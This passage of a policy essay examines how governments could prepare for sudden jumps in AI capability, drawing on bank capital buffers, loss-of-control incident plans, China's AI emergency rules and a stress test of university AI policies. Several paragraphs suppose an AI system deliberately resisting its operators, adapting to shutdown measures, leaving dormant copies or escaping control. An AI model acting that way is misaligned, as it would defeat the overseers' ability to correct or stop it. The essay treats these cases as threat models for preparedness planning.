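The other safeguard is a capital buffer that banks build up in good times and may draw on in bad ones. Spain introduced an early version in 2000. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues (2017) found that in the later financial crisis, an extra percentage point of this buffer raised banks' lending to firms by about 9 percentage points and helped the firms keep more of their workers. The buffers were still far too small to cover the losses, and Spain borrowed about €41 billion from its European partners to rescue its banks.

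COVID-19 showed that it matters when banks start building a buffer. The Bank of England had required banks to hold a 1% buffer even when risks looked normal. In March 2020 it cut the rate to zero, which it said would support up to £190 billion of lending. Most euro-area countries had kept their rate at zero while they waited for signs of a credit boom, so they had nothing of this kind to release. It is hard to tell how much the British cut achieved, since the government was also guaranteeing loans, but the Bank at least had a buffer to release. International regulators have since endorsed the British approach.

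An AI office whose budget depends on the previous year's incidents is in the euro area's position, while an office that keeps a fixed reserve of money and trained evaluators is in Britain's. The reserve would need protection from ministers who think its staff are idle, just as a stress test needs protection from bankers who think it is unrealistic.

### Plans and exercises for AI incidents

In 2025 two groups at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed ways to prepare for a loss of control over AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) summarises both proposals. Somani and colleagues' framework for emergency preparedness stresses the readiness of each organisation and coordination among them. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that governments should start planning urgently, and outlined the institutions they would need first.

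Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental loss of control from deliberate resistance by an AI system, which affects how much a government can do in advance. An accident, such as many AI agents competing for electricity faster than people can follow, stops once the agents are disconnected from each other. Circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets could do this automatically and be reset quickly, and engineers could install them now with fairly little political opposition. An AI system that was deliberately resisting its operators would adapt to automatic measures, so people would have to authorise each further step, from isolating a few machines to shutting down data centres or networks. They would also have to remove the system before restoring service, because it might have left dormant copies behind.

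The strongest measures could do enormous damage. A prolonged power cut, for example, would stop medical equipment and food deliveries, and a minister who expected this might hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient, partly so that leaders would be willing to order a shutdown. Those investments would also help in a storm or a war.

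Less drastic limits can reduce how often anyone needs such plans. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, suggest giving an AI system only the access and authority its task requires. This works without a forecast of what the system will be able to do.

China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Zhang and colleagues note that the national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The system has four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Guidelines issued that September apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The researchers propose that China require if-then policies for prevention and early warning, because its current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security faults. A survey they cite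 found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk test results.

The system had a small trial early in 2026, when OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone could download, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Officials warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data, and they promptly moved to restrict it in state-owned companies and government agencies. The episode showed that regulators could act fast against a familiar kind of harm in organisations the state controls, but a catastrophic capability at a private developer would be a much harder case.

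The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries as of the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response and cross-border exercises were also clear weaknesses.

Exercises are useful during a long calm because they give people experience that events have not. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular simulations of past incidents and near misses so that staff remember them. These simulations would also help with turnover, which may have eroded flood insurance. But Britain's pandemic exercises of 2016 revealed serious gaps that officials then did not fix. Each exercise therefore needs a named person who must report by a fixed date on what has changed since.

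### Where university policies gave out

Institutions can test their written rules for the same weakness without waiting for an incident. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, checked 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios. The scenarios were grouped into families in which the activity stayed the same while the AI became more independent. In one family, AI first helps a student draft an assignment, then produces the assignment, and finally completes a whole semester's work alone.

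For each of the 75 pairs of university and scenario, Poudyal asked whether the documents led to a decision that somebody could be held accountable for. That required, among other things, a person with authority to decide, criteria, a procedure and a way to seek review. A strong element could not make up for a missing one, because a clear ethical principle doesn't help a student if nobody has the power to apply it.

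| Role of the AI | Cases with a workable route to a decision |
|---|---|
| Assists a person | 16 of 25 |
| Carries out a task for a person | 4 of 25 |
| Acts on its own | 0 of 25 |

Of the 75 cases, 55 (73%) were indeterminate. The documents never directly contradicted one another, and they always named somebody who might be responsible. In 50 cases, though, they gave that person too little guidance on how to decide. Similarly, the American government had no agreed standard when it forced Fable offline in June 2026.

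The study found rules that fit the AI people already know but stop working as AI becomes more independent. Planning for continuity would produce rules like these, but the study doesn't show that smooth progress caused the gaps. It is also limited because one researcher did all the coding, the universities may have internal procedures that the public can't see, and sensible staff often manage without a written rule. A ministry could run the same test on its own rules in a few weeks.

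### What preparing costs

Money is the easiest cost to weigh, even without a reliable probability. Suppose a testing team costs £20 million a year and would prevent £1 billion of damage if a jump came. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of a jump is above 2%. The analyst who had seen eight smooth years put that chance at 1.9% in an ordinary year and 35% in the year when AI automates research. By her estimates, the team is well worth its cost in the year of automation but falls just short in other years. If it also prevents £5 million of everyday harm each year, its net cost falls to £15 million and the break-even chance to 1.5%, so it is worth funding every year. Everyday benefits can therefore justify the spending even when people disagree about how likely a jump is.

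False alarms are harder to avoid. Suppose one model in fifty is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones, so about five in six alarms are false. If every alarm led to a shutdown, developers and the public would soon stop trusting the test. If the first alarm leads only to a limited release and a second, independent test that is equally accurate, about 26 models are flagged by both tests, and 16 of those are dangerous. However, the two-test process misses four dangerous models instead of two.

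Vague language makes this problem worse. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of "loss of control". They think this could lead people to raise the alarm over minor faults and miss real early warnings. They propose separate terms for a deviation that is easy to contain, a serious but containable loss of control, and a permanent one. With such a scale, an official could report a minor incident without seeming to predict a catastrophe.

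Emergency powers can themselves do harm. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), compared how countries with different constitutions coped with natural disasters. More people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Human rights also suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier. A government might similarly misuse a power to switch off AI, by targeting a company that had displeased it or a service its critics relied on.

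Part of the remedy is to set the right defaults, which the self-renewing Ten Year Rule got backwards. For AI, the staff, tests and reporting channels should continue unless someone makes the case for ending them. An order restricting a model should lapse after a few weeks unless a legislature or court extends it. A government can then act quickly without keeping an exceptional power just because nobody ended it.

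A government that regulates early may lock in a bad rule, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". To address it, Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends rules that would remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, with triggers set in advance and a review every three or six months. That is sensible, but nobody has tested the framework, and frequent reviews would give lobbyists more chances to influence the rules.

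Anthropic tried to avoid premature detail by asking developers for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of listing the tests the model must pass. It concedes that people may disagree widely about what counts as a strong argument. A law could set the rules that are unlikely to become outdated, such as who decides, how quickly, and what right of appeal exists. It could leave the tests to an agency that can change them.

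### What is worth having anyway

Several of these measures would be useful even if no jump ever came:

| Measure | Use if progress stays smooth | Use after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | Shows which faults keep recurring | Tells governments early that something has changed |
| A lead agency with working contacts | Speeds up the response to ordinary breaches | Avoids weeks of argument about who is in charge |
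| Permanent testing staff | Check routine releases | Can measure the new model at once |
| Narrow access for AI agents | Limits damage from everyday mistakes | Limits what a stronger system can reach |
| Published criteria and appeals | Make decisions more consistent | Make improvised recalls less likely |

Most of these measures are inexpensive, and they include the parts of a response that take longest to create. They would do little to stop a developer that refused to cooperate or a system that had already escaped.

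Large emergency stocks, national systems for shutting down computing power, and protection against theft by foreign states are expensive, and all but the stocks would be of little use if progress were gradual. A government can still draw up the plans, pass the law that limits their use, and put off most of the spending until an agreed sign appears. The sign has to come early, though, and one obvious candidate, a doubling in the pace of AI progress at a leading company, may already have appeared. A government that had chosen this sign would have had to start building in November 2026, based on METR's estimate for Anthropic.
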